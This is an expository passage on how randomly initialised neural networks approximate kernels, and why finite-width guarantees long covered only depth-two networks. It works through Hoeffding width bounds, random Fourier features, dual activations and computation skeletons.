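# Kernel approximation by randomly initialised neural networks, and why the guarantees long stopped at depth two

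## Random networks, kernels and the meaning of depth two

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training usually starts from weights chosen at random. If the network is wide enough, it already computes a measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel, that hardly depends on which random weights were chosen. The theory of learning with kernels is well understood, so this gives a way to prove things about networks that are otherwise hard to analyse. Until 2016, nearly every proof that a network of a stated, finite size behaves this way covered only networks with a single hidden layer, which have depth two by the most common count.

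### Networks and how to count their layers

A feed-forward network passes an input, which is a list of numbers, through a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it, sometimes adds a constant, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation. Two common activations are the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), and the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The output layer usually has no activation and gives plain weighted sums. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, r. With one hidden layer and one output, the whole network is the function

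f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … + vᵣσ(wᵣ·x),

where wᵢ is the list of weights leading into neuron i and vᵢ is the weight from that neuron to the output.

Random Gaussian initialisation means drawing each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance is smaller for neurons with more inputs, so that the weighted sums are typically about 1 in size at every width. For an input of length 1 and first-layer weights of variance 1, each sum wᵢ·x is exactly standard normal.

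Depth is the number of layers of weights. The network above has two, the w's and the v's, and a network with L hidden layers has depth L + 1. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) counts this way, but the counts in other papers can differ by one. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2017; first presented in 2016) describes an architecture by a "computation skeleton", a graph of activations whose depth is the length of the longest path from an input. The skeleton leaves out the output weights, so a skeleton of depth 1 stands for networks of depth two. *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks* (Liang and Tran-Bach, 2020) uses both counts. Its "two-layer" network has one hidden layer, while its "L-layer" kernel belongs to a network with L hidden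 layers.

### Kernels, kernel spaces and norms

A kernel is a function of two inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors, k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). The feature map Φ takes each input to its feature vector, which may have infinitely many components.

Take inputs with two coordinates and the degree-two polynomial kernel k(x, x′) = (x·x′)². Multiplying out gives

(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)² = x₁²x₁′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′ + x₂²x₂′²,

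which is the inner product of Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with Φ(x′). Evaluating the left side takes one inner product and one squaring, and nobody has to write the features down. That saving is small here and very large when the features number in the millions.

The kernel space, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), contains the functions that are linear in the features. In the example, these are the functions ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂². A function's norm is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it from the features. In the example the norm is √(a² + b²/2 + c²), so x₁x₂ has norm 1/√2, about 0.71, and 100x₁x₂ has norm 71. The function x₁ is not in the space.

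The norm determines how much data a learner needs. Suppose that k(x, x) = 1 for every input, and that the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) is convex and changes no faster than the prediction does. Then about (M/ε)² examples are enough to come within ε of the best function of norm at most M. Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, quotes this standard result and notes that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For M = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10,000 examples; for M = 1,000 and the same ε, it is 100 million. The phrase "functions of moderate norm" recurs because a function can belong to a kernel space but have a norm so large that learning it takes an impractical amount of data.

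### Three kernels that come from one network

The *empirical kernel* belongs to one actual draw of the weights. One runs x and x′ through the hidden layers, takes the inner product of the two lists of outputs from the last hidden layer, and divides by the width. For one hidden layer,

k_w(x, x′) = (1/r)·[σ(w₁·x)σ(w₁·x′) + … + σ(wᵣ·x)σ(wᵣ·x′)].

Here, the outputs of the hidden neurons are random features, meaning randomly drawn functions of the input whose averaged products estimate a kernel. Drawing the weights again gives a slightly different empirical kernel.

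The *conjugate kernel* is the fixed kernel that the empirical kernel approaches as the width grows. At depth two it is the expected value of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) over a random w. For example, if the inputs have length 1 and the activation is σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, then w·x and w·x′ are standard normal variables X and Y with correlation ρ = x·x′. Since the expected value of X²Y² is 1 + 2ρ², the expected product of the activations is (1 + 2ρ² − 1)/2 = ρ². So the conjugate kernel of this network is (x·x′)², the polynomial kernel from above. The conjugate kernel is also called the compositional kernel or the NNGP kernel, for "neural network Gaussian process". Usage varies, and *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023) uses "conjugate kernel" for the matrix of inner products from one finite network, which is the empirical kernel up to scaling.

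The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights as the feature vector, so it measures how much a small training step on x would change the prediction at x′. The derivative of the output with respect to vᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x), so the last layer contributes the empirical kernel, up to scaling, and the lower layers add further terms. Jacot and colleagues introduced the NTK after Daniely's paper, to describe networks in which every layer is trained.

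### What the random layer already contains

The central claim of the subject is about randomly initialised networks before training. If such a network is wide enough, then with high probability we can closely approximate any given function of moderate norm in the conjugate kernel's space by choosing only the output weights and leaving all the other weights at their random values.

The polynomial example makes this concrete. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, and consider a hidden neuron whose two random input weights are p and q. Give that neuron the output weight pq/(√2·r). The network's output is then the average, over all r neurons, of

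pq·[(px₁ + qx₂)² − 1]/2.

The expected value of this expression is x₁x₂. The average of r independent copies approximates x₁x₂ with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√r. The mean square of pq/√2 is 1/2, which equals the squared norm of x₁x₂. This is an instance of a general result. *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions* (Bach, 2015) shows that a function belongs to the kernel space exactly when it is an average of the random features under some weighting with finite mean square, and that its squared norm is the smallest mean square that works. A function of large norm needs large output weights on some neurons, so the average converges more slowly.

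A learner does not know the target, so it cannot write down such weights, but it can train the output weights by minimising the training error. With the hidden layers fixed, the network's output is linear in the output weights, so for the usual losses this error is convex in them. Convex problems have no local minima that are not global, and standard methods solve them efficiently.

Convexity alone would be of little use. Livni and colleagues point out that if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, random hidden weights will generally let the output layer fit the training data perfectly, but that networks of this size will overfit and predict badly on new data. The kernel claim is more useful because it compares the network with a definite class of functions, and because the bound on the norm also controls the error on new data.

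### Why this was worth proving

At the time, theory gave almost no reason to expect neural network training to work. Livni and colleagues review the negative results. A depth-two network with threshold activations (1 if the sum is positive, 0 otherwise) can represent an intersection of halfspaces, with each hidden neuron checking one linear inequality and the output neuron checking that all of them hold. Finding the weights that best fit a training set is NP-hard for such networks, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. Even getting close to the best fit is infeasible in the worst case.

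Under assumptions from cryptography or average-case complexity, no efficient algorithm predicts well on all such problems, even if it may return some other kind of predictor and a small depth-two network generated the data exactly. This holds as long as the number of hidden neurons grows with the input dimension, however slowly. The result carries over to ReLU and sigmoid networks unless one restricts the weights quite severely. Daniely and colleagues remark that, taken literally, the theory makes it hard to do even marginally better than random guessing with very small networks of depth two. In practice, people were routinely training much larger and deeper networks.

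The kernel claim does not contradict the hardness results, because it is much weaker. The hardness results concern every function that a network can represent with some setting of its weights, whereas the kernel claim covers only functions of moderate norm in one particular space, which do not in general include intersections of many halfspaces. Daniely and colleagues therefore say that it explains "in part" why training finds good weights. Still, it was one of the few positive statements available that applied to standard networks without special assumptions about where the data came from.

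### Limits and explicit widths

The link between random networks and kernels predates these papers. In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that, as the width of a network with one hidden layer of random weights goes to infinity, its output behaves like a Gaussian process, a random function that a kernel describes completely. Christopher Williams then computed the kernels for particular activations.

Results of this kind are limit theorems. Liang and Tran-Bach give a modern version for deep networks: for two fixed inputs, as the width of a layer goes to infinity, the normalised inner product of that layer's outputs converges to a fixed function of the inner product one layer below. The theorem gives no bound on the width needed to come close to the limit, so it would hold even if that width were far too large for any practical network.

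A finite-width guarantee gives a width that is enough to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability of failure. Rahimi and Recht proved one in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) for random sinusoids, which approximate the Gaussian kernel and others that depend only on the difference x − x′. By their bound, about 1,060 random frequencies are enough to approximate the kernel value for a fixed pair of inputs to within 0.1, with a failure probability of at most 1 per cent. Learning theory needs finite-width guarantees because an algorithm counts as efficient only if the network it trains has a reasonable size.

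### Daniely's remark

The question of depth comes from a short passage on related work in Daniely's 2017 paper, whose main result is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, competes with the best moderate-norm function in the conjugate kernel space even when it trains all the layers. He first lists a dozen or so papers that associate kernels with networks, those of Neal and Williams among them. He then picks out the ones that also prove concentration, meaning that a random draw of the weights is rich enough, with high probability, to approximate the functions in the kernel space. There are six:

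- Rahimi and Recht's paper of 2007 and its sequel of 2009, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*;
- Kar and Karnick (2012), in *Random Feature Maps for Dot Product Kernels*;
- two papers by Francis Bach, one of 2014 on convex neural networks and the one of 2015 on random feature expansions;
- the 2016 paper by Daniely, Frostig and Singer.

Apart from the last, Daniely writes, these results "apply just to depth-2 networks".

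Kernels for deep networks existed by then. In 2009, Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul had composed kernels to imitate deep networks, and others had done the same for convolutional networks. But no one had proved that an actual deep network, with a stated number of random neurons in each layer, approximates such a kernel.

"Depth two" is also a slightly loose description of some of the earlier work. The features in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* can be any bounded random functions of the input, and the experiments use decision stumps, which only check whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold. Kar and Karnick build each feature by multiplying together several random projections of the input, which no ordinary neuron does. Like a depth-two network, these constructions have one layer of random features, each drawn independently and computed directly from the input, followed by one layer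 of trained weights.

Kar and Karnick's paper is a partial exception to Daniely's remark. One section approximates a composition of two kernels, in which a dot-product kernel is applied to the value of another kernel, and the kernel of a deeper network has this form. But their algorithm draws independent copies of the inner features for each outer feature. In an ordinary deep network, all the neurons in the second hidden layer take input from the same first hidden layer, so an unlucky draw there affects all of them. Daniely's remark still seems to be right for the kind of networks people train.

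## How the depth-two guarantee is proved

The proof has three steps. The first shows that the empirical kernel is close to the conjugate kernel for one pair of inputs. The second extends this to many pairs, or to every pair in a region. The third moves from kernel values to functions that the network can compute. The proof uses standard tools from probability theory. Most later work on depth two focused on reducing the number of neurons required.

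### One pair of inputs

Fix two inputs x and x′. With one hidden layer, the empirical kernel is the average of the r products σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′). The weight vectors are independent draws from one distribution, so the products are independent too, and each has expected value k(x, x′). Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average can stray from its mean. If every product lies between −B and B, then

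Pr(|k_w(x, x′) − k(x, x′)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−rε²/(2B²)).

The bound decays exponentially in r because the r deviations from the mean are independent. Let S be their sum and take any t > 0. Independence makes the expected value of exp(t·S) a product of r expected values. Each of these is at most exp(t²B²/2), since the products being averaged stay within an interval of length 2B. If the average is too high by ε or more, then S is at least rε and exp(t·S) is at least exp(trε). By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative variable can far exceed its mean, this happens with probability at most exp(rt²B²/2 − trε). Choosing t = ε/B² minimises this bound, giving exp(−rε²/(2B²)). The same bound holds for averages that are too low, which accounts for the factor of 2 in front of the exponential.

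Solving for the width gives r = (2B²/ε²)·ln(2/δ), where δ is the acceptable failure probability. For B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 200·ln(200), or about 1,060. Halving the error quadruples the width, but lowering δ to one in a million, with B and ε unchanged, raises it only to about 2,900. The input dimension does not appear in the formula.

For a sigmoid network, the products lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1/2 from each puts them between −1/2 and 1/2, and 265 neurons are then enough for the same accuracy. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. But with Gaussian weights, very large products are very rare, and related inequalities give a bound of the same form for small ε, with a different constant.

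### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht worked in the other direction. They started from a kernel that people already used and looked for random features that would average to it. Their method for these shift-invariant kernels, functions of x − x′ alone, rests on a classical result, Bochner's theorem. This says that a continuous function k(x − x′) is a kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. If k(0) = 1, the measure is a probability distribution p over frequencies ω, and

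k(x − x′) = expected value of cos(ω·(x − x′)).

Each random frequency ω gives two features, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). Multiplying each by its counterpart at x′ and adding the products gives cos(ω·(x − x′)), because cos(a − b) = cos a·cos b + sin a·sin b. This estimate of the kernel is correct on average and lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with B = 1.

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the distribution p is the standard normal, so the construction is a depth-two network with Gaussian weights in the first layer and sine and cosine activations. For the Laplacian kernel, which decays exponentially in the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, the weights come from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution instead.

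A variant with one feature per frequency looks more like a standard neuron. It uses √2·cos(ω·x + b), with a random constant b between 0 and 2π. The products now range from −2 to 2, so the same bound requires four times as many draws.

### From one pair to a whole region

A learner needs the kernel to be accurate on all pairs of training inputs at once. The simplest tool for this is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events need not be independent, so the bound applies even though all the pairs share the same random neurons. Ten thousand inputs form about 50 million pairs, so for a total failure probability of 1 per cent, each pair may fail with probability 0.01 divided by 50 million. The number of features needed depends only on the logarithm of this probability, so about 4,600 are enough.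 A million inputs need about 6,450.

The exponential in Hoeffding's inequality is essential here. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, bounds the failure probability by 1/(rε²) when the products lie between −1 and 1. With that bound, one pair would require 10,000 features, which is tolerable, but all pairs of the ten thousand inputs would require 500 billion.

New inputs can come from anywhere in a region, and a region contains infinitely many pairs. Rahimi and Recht handle this with a covering argument. For their sine and cosine features, the error at (x, x′) depends only on the difference Δ = x − x′, so it is enough to control it for every possible Δ. The argument goes as follows:

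- Cover the set of differences with balls of a small radius h. In d dimensions, (4D/h)ᵈ balls are enough, where D is the diameter of the region.
- Use Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to make the error less than ε/2 at the centre of every ball.
- Show that the error changes slowly. If its slope is nowhere more than ε/(2h), then it changes by at most ε/2 between a centre and any other point of the same ball, so the total stays below ε. Rahimi and Recht bound the mean square of the steepest slope by σ_p², the mean squared length of a random frequency, and Markov's inequality does the rest.
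- Choose h to balance the two ways of failing. Small balls make the slope condition easy to meet but increase the number of centres.

The result is that some pair in the region has an error of ε or more with probability at most

2⁸·(σ_p·D/ε)²·exp(−rε²/(4(d + 2))),

where r is the number of frequencies. The number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension, but it enters the width through its logarithm, so the width grows only in proportion to d, up to a logarithmic factor. For the Gaussian kernel on the unit ball in ten dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound gives about 88,500 frequencies. This is a lot more than 4,600, but it covers every pair of inputs the learner could ever meet.

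In practice, far fewer frequencies can be enough. Rahimi and Recht ran ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on their features for five standard datasets. On Adult, which has 32,000 training examples with 123 coordinates, 500 frequencies gave a test error of 14.9 per cent after nine seconds, while an exact kernel method took seven minutes to reach 15.1 per cent. In 123 dimensions, the bound requires more than 500,000 frequencies to get every kernel value within 0.1. On Forest Cover, however, 5,000 frequencies gave an error of 11.6 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for the exact method, which took 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht attributed this to the task, where memorising local detail helps more than smooth interpolation. A second kind of random feature from the same paper, which records the cell of a randomly shifted grid that an input falls in, also reached 2.2 per cent,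 in 25 minutes.

### Kernels of the inner product

An ordinary depth-two network with Gaussian weights has a slightly different type of kernel. The distribution of the weights is the same in every direction, so for inputs of length 1 the conjugate kernel depends only on the inner product x·x′, as (x·x′)² did in the earlier example. Kar and Karnick proved the first two steps for kernels of this type, f(x·x′). Schoenberg showed in 1942 that such a function is a kernel in every dimension exactly when f has a power series a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … with no negative coefficients.

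Each of their features estimates one randomly chosen term of the series. A fair coin, tossed until it lands heads, determines the term: N is the number of tails, so N = n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The feature multiplies together the inner products of x with N vectors of random signs and scales the result by the square root of a_N·2ᴺ⁺¹. For a single sign vector ω, the expected value of (ω·x)(ω·x′) is x·x′, so the product over N independent vectors has expected value (x·x′)ᴺ. The scaling cancels the probability of drawing N, and summing over N gives the whole series.

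Drawing N by coin tosses keeps the product of the features bounded, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. If N were drawn with probability a_N instead, the product could be as large as R²ᴺ, where R bounds the sum of the absolute coordinates of an input. Since N has no upper limit, the product would be unbounded for R above 1. With the coin, the factor a_N·2ᴺ⁺¹ keeps it below 2f(2R²). This bound is crude because it adds up all the terms of a series when only the largest matters. For f(t) = eᵗ and R = 1, it equals 14.8, and Kar and Karnick's inequality then requires about 926,000 features to approximate the kernel within 0.1 for a single pair of inputs. The largest term is 4, and Hoeffding's inequality with B = 4 requires about 17,000 features.

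The error of these features does not depend only on x − x′, so Kar and Karnick also change the covering argument to cover pairs of inputs instead of differences. This squares the number of balls, which at most doubles the logarithm. As with the Fourier features, the number of features is of order d/ε² up to a logarithmic factor, but it also grows with the square of the bound on the products.

### From kernel values to functions

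Once the kernel values are accurate, some functions follow at once. Suppose that the target is a weighted sum of kernels centred on N inputs,

f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + … + c_N·k(x_N, x).

Replacing k by the empirical kernel k_w gives a function that is linear in the outputs of the hidden neurons, so some choice of output weights produces it exactly. This function differs from f by at most ε·(|c₁| + … + |c_N|). But the sum can be far larger than the norm of f, for example when many of the coefficients are large and nearly cancel, so it is better to approximate f directly.

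*Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* does this for targets of the form f(x) = ∫α(w)φ(x; w)dw, where φ(x; w) is a feature between −1 and 1 and α(w) is the weight that f places on it. The condition is that |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w) for every w, where p is the density from which the features come. In other words, f may not rely heavily on features that are unlikely to turn up. The theorem says that after r random draws, with probability at least 1 − δ, there are output weights of size at most C/r for which the root-mean-square error is at most

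(C/√r)·(1 + √(2·ln(1/δ))).

For C = 1, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 1,630 features. For C = 10 it takes a hundred times as many.

The proof gives feature wᵢ the output weight α(wᵢ)/(r·p(wᵢ)). The network's output is then an average of r independent random functions, each with size at most C and expected value f. The variance of an average of independent terms falls like 1/r, for functions as for numbers, so the expected distance from f is at most C/√r. Replacing any one draw moves the average by at most 2C/r, so McDiarmid's concentration inequality gives an exponential bound on the probability that the distance is much larger than expected. The dimension does not appear in the bound, and the proof needs no covering, because the theorem controls the error averaged over a distribution of inputs rather than the worst error in a region.

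The theorem's guarantee applies to a target f fixed before the features are drawn. It does not guarantee that a single draw works for every function in the class at once. Rahimi and Recht point out that this is how the theorem avoids the known lower bounds for fixed sets of features. The guarantee is enough for learning because only the best predictor in the class needs a good approximation, and the data distribution determines that predictor before the weights are drawn.

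The condition on α is stricter than membership of the kernel space. An example is the Gaussian kernel on the whole real line with the target exp(−x²/(2s²)), a bump of spread s. The target's weight function α(ω) is proportional to exp(−s²ω²/2), while p(ω) is proportional to exp(−ω²/2). The ratio α/p is bounded only if s is at least 1. Membership requires only that the ratio have a finite mean square under p, which holds whenever s is greater than 1/√2, about 0.71. So a bump of spread 0.8 is in the kernel space, but the 2009 theorem does not cover it for any C.

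Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, gives a short argument that covers the whole space. Let M be the norm of f. For the best choice of α, the ratio α/p has mean square M². Since the features lie between −1 and 1, each term of the average has variance at most M², and the average of r terms has mean square error at most M²/r. About (M/ε)² features are therefore enough for a root mean square error of ε, which is 10,000 features for M = 10 and ε = 0.1.

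Making the error small with high probability at each of many inputs is harder, because the ratio can be unbounded and Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded terms. Daniely sets every ratio above 2M²/ε to zero, which shifts the mean by at most ε/2, and then applies Hoeffding's inequality. The number of features required rises to the order of (M/ε)⁴. In the same example, with δ = 0.01, that is 17 billion features for a single input. The number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms, which is very wide, and not their variance, which is still at most M². Bernstein's inequality uses both, and with the same truncation it requires about 700,000 features.

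### Training the output weights

A learner has to fit the output weights to data instead. The 2009 paper does this with n training examples, by minimising a convex loss subject to the limit C/r on the size of each weight. With high probability, the expected loss of the result exceeds the best in the class by at most a constant times

C·(1/√n + 1/√r).

The second term is the approximation error from above. The first is the error from learning from a finite sample, and it does not depend on r. The proof measures how well the class could fit random labels, and the limit on the weights keeps this at or below C/√n however many neurons there are. So a very wide random layer need not overfit, provided the output weights stay small. Rahimi and Recht dropped the limit in their experiments, but in 500 runs on Adult with different numbers of features, the largest output weight still shrank roughly in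 proportion to 1/r, as the theory requires.

As Daniely observed in 2017, results of this kind amount to polynomial-time guarantees for SGD when it trains only the last layer.

### Better weights and the decay of eigenvalues

An error of order 1/√r is typical of Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an integral by averaging the function at random points. Quadrature rules also use function values, but with carefully chosen weights, and often need far fewer points. Bach showed that quadrature rules based on kernels are a special case of random feature expansions, and he analysed the two together. In the proofs above, a formula sets each output weight from its own feature alone, as in Monte Carlo. Choosing the weights jointly can do much better, by an amount that depends on the kernel's eigenvalues.

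These are the eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … of the operator that takes a function g to the average of k(x, y)g(y) over random inputs y. Its eigenfunctions form a basis, and if f has coefficients b₁, b₂, … in that basis, its squared norm in the kernel space is b₁²/μ₁ + b₂²/μ₂ + …. A function of norm 1 can therefore have only a tiny component along an eigenfunction with a tiny eigenvalue. Dropping the components with eigenvalues below ε² changes such a function by at most ε in root mean square. The remaining components lie in a space whose dimension is the number of eigenvalues that are at least ε². No smaller set of features can approximate all functions of norm 1 to better than ε. Bach proved that random features can come close to this minimum, with upper and lower bounds that depend only on the eigenvalues and match up to logarithmic factors.

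The saving can be large. One of Bach's running examples is a space of periodic functions on [0, 1] with a given number of square-integrable derivatives. With two derivatives, the eigenvalue at frequency m falls like 1/m⁴ and occurs twice, once for a sine and once for a cosine. For ε = 0.01, only frequencies up to 10 matter, which gives 21 dimensions including the constant function. The Monte Carlo count, 1/ε², is 10,000.

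Bach's upper bound requires the features to come from a distribution that favours those that matter most for the given kernel and input distribution. Standard random initialisation instead draws the weights from the same Gaussian whatever the data look like, so a randomly initialised network does not automatically get the smaller feature count.

### How many features regression needs

A learner with n examples cannot find the target exactly, so approximating the kernel much more accurately than the data warrant is pointless. In the 2009 bound, the two error terms balance when the number of features r is about n, and Bach's basic result for learning gives the same number. Using as many features as examples removes most of the computational advantage over an exact kernel method.

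Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, showed that this is too pessimistic for the squared loss. They compared ridge regression on r random features with full kernel ridge regression, which uses the exact kernel. In the worst case, the full method comes within a constant times 1/√n of the best function in the kernel space, and no method can improve on that rate. They proved that ridge regression on random features achieves the same rate when r is only about √n·log n, with the features drawn from the original distribution. They assume bounded features, bounded labels, a large enough sample, and a kernel space that contains a best function.

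Counting eigenvalues makes this number of features plausible. The penalty in the regression has strength 1/√n, and it suppresses any component whose eigenvalue is much smaller than that. If the features are at most 1 in size, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so no more than √n of them can exceed 1/√n. The features therefore have to capture only about √n directions, and the extra logarithmic factor is needed because they are drawn at random.

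For a million examples, √n·ln n is about 14,000, ignoring the constant in the theorem. Full kernel regression stores n² kernel values and takes time of order n³. With √n features, storage falls to n√n and time to n², up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the example requires about a billion stored numbers instead of a trillion.

If the target is smoother than the worst case, the error of both methods can fall faster than 1/√n. Rudi and Rosasco show that random features can achieve this faster rate, but may need more than √n features to do so. Sampling the features from a distribution adapted to the problem, as Bach proposed, reduces the number needed, in some cases to well below √n. This requires either some knowledge of the data distribution or a preliminary step that estimates the sampling distribution from the data.

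### Independent draws from a fixed distribution

All these proofs treat the features as independent draws from a distribution that is fixed in advance. Daniely's 2026 paper defines a random features scheme as a function φ(x; w) together with a probability distribution for w, from which r independent draws are made. Independence splits the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality into r factors and makes the variance of the average fall like 1/r. Because the distribution is fixed, every feature has the same known kernel as its mean, and the theorems can measure the target's weights against the distribution's density p. Even the special distributions of Bach and of Rudi and Rosasco are fixed before the final draw. A network with one hidden layer automatically has independent features from a fixed distribution, because the output of neuron i depends only on the input x and its own weights wᵢ, which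 the initialisation draws separately for each neuron.

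## Which architectures have a kernel, and how to compute it

A network with several random hidden layers also has a conjugate kernel, and for a large family of architectures it can be computed in a few lines of arithmetic. Each activation contributes a function of a single number, and the network's connections determine how to combine these functions. Daniely and colleagues described the general method in 2016. Their finite-width theorem compares real networks with the kernel this method produces.

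### The dual activation

Let X and Y be standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The dual activation of σ is the function

σ̂(ρ) = expected value of σ(X)σ(Y).

As in the earlier polynomial example, w·x and w·x′ are such a pair for inputs of length 1, so the conjugate kernel of a depth-two network is σ̂(x·x′). Normalising the activation means multiplying it by a constant so that σ(X) has mean square 1. This makes σ̂(1) = 1, so every input has similarity 1 to itself.

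The way to compute σ̂ is to expand σ in Hermite polynomials, which begin

h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

Under the standard normal distribution, the normalised Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, … each have mean square 1, and the product of any two different ones has mean 0. Every activation σ with a finite mean square under this distribution has an expansion σ = a₀h₀ + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …. These polynomials are useful here because, if X and Y are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the expected value of hₘ(X)hₙ(Y) is ρⁿ when m = n and 0 otherwise.

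This follows from the standard identity that exp(tz − t²/2) is the sum of tⁿhₙ(z)/√(n!) over all n. The expected value of exp(sX − s²/2)·exp(tY − t²/2) is exp(stρ), because sX + tY is normal with variance s² + t² + 2stρ. The power series of exp(stρ) contains only terms in which s and t have the same exponent, namely (st)ⁿρⁿ/n!. Matching these terms with the expected value of the product of the two Hermite sums gives the rule.

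Multiplying out σ(X)σ(Y) and applying the rule to each term leaves

σ̂(ρ) = a₀² + a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + ….

The coefficients are squares, so none is negative. By Schoenberg's theorem, σ̂(x·x′) is therefore a kernel for unit vectors in every dimension. Conversely, given any series with non-negative coefficients b₀, b₁, … that have a finite sum, the activation with Hermite coefficients √b₀, √b₁, … has that series as its dual. This activation is not unique, because squaring discards the signs of the Hermite coefficients. For example, σ(z) and σ(−z) always have the same dual.

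For a normalised activation, the coefficients sum to 1, and Liang and Tran-Bach read them as probabilities. Then σ̂(ρ) is the expected value of ρᴺ, where N is a random whole number that equals n with probability aₙ². Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Characterizing the spectrum of the NTK via a power series expansion* that the infinite-width neural tangent kernel is also a power series in x·x′ with non-negative coefficients, at any depth, for unit inputs and suitably scaled weights.

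### The duals of common activations

Some duals can be computed without an expansion. The step activation is √2 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, so the product of its values at w·x and w·x′ is 2 when both are positive and 0 otherwise. If the angle between x and x′ is θ, a random direction w has a positive inner product with both with probability (π − θ)/(2π). The dual is twice this probability, 1 − θ/π, where θ = arccos ρ.

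The ReLU's dual follows from the step's, because the derivative of an activation's dual is the dual of the activation's derivative. The derivative of the normalised ReLU, √2·max(0, z), is the step activation, so the ReLU's dual is the antiderivative of 1 − arccos(ρ)/π that equals 1 at ρ = 1.

| Normalised activation | Dual activation | Value at ρ = 0 | Value at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, z | ρ | 0 | 0.5 |
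| Step, √2 if z > 0, else 0 | 1 − arccos(ρ)/π | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| ReLU, √2·max(0, z) | [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)·ρ]/π | 0.318 | 0.609 |
| Exponential, eᶻ⁻¹ | e^(ρ − 1) | 0.368 | 0.607 |

(Daniely and colleagues print the exponential activation as eˣ⁻², which is a slip, since that function does not have mean square 1. Their dual is correct.)

For unit vectors, e^(ρ − 1) equals exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the Gaussian kernel that Rahimi and Recht approximated with random cosines. The exponential and cosine activations therefore give the same kernel, but the exponential is unbounded and its averages converge much more slowly.

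The series for the ReLU begins 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(24π). The first three coefficients add up to 0.977, so its kernel is close to a quadratic polynomial. Apart from ρ, the series contains no odd powers.

### Stacking layers

In a second hidden layer, each neuron forms two weighted sums of the first layer's outputs, one for x and one for x′, using the same Gaussian weights. Given those outputs, the sums are again jointly normal. With the usual scaling, their variances and covariance are the values of the first layer's empirical kernel. If the first layer is very wide, these are close to 1, 1 and σ̂(ρ), so the expected product of the neuron's two outputs is close to σ̂(σ̂(ρ)). This argument doesn't establish how close it is at a given width, which is a harder question.

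Each ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike, which becomes a serious problem over many layers. An initial correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.609 after one layer and 0.684 after two. Inputs at right angles go from a correlation of 0 to 0.318 and then to 0.494. Even opposite inputs, which start at −1, reach 0.318 after two layers.

If random biases contribute a share β of the variance of each neuron's sum and the weights contribute the rest, each layer applies σ̂ to (1 − β)ρ + β instead of ρ. With β = 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.643 after one ReLU layer. Biases also add the odd powers of ρ missing from the ReLU's dual, since expanding ((1 − β)ρ + β)⁴ produces a ρ³ term.

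### Computation skeletons

Some real architectures connect a neuron to only part of the layer below. Daniely and colleagues describe the wiring with a computation skeleton, a directed acyclic graph with one output node and an activation at every non-input node. An input example has n coordinates, each a unit vector. A binary feature can be encoded as +1 or −1, a category as one of several perpendicular unit vectors, and a number z between −1 and 1 as the point (sin(πz/2), cos(πz/2)) on a circle.

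The skeleton defines a kernel node by node:

- At the input node for coordinate i, the kernel is the inner product of the i-th coordinates of x and x′.
- At any other node, take the average of the kernels at the nodes that feed into it, and apply the node's dual activation to this average.

The skeleton's kernel is the kernel at its output node. If all the activations are normalised, it equals 1 whenever the two inputs are the same.

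A fully connected layer is a single node that takes input from every node below it. A convolutional layer has several nodes, each of which takes input from a window of neighbouring nodes. The width is the number of nodes in a window, and the stride is the number of places the window shifts from one node to the next. For example, four input coordinates with width 2 and stride 1 give three nodes, which take input from coordinates 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4.

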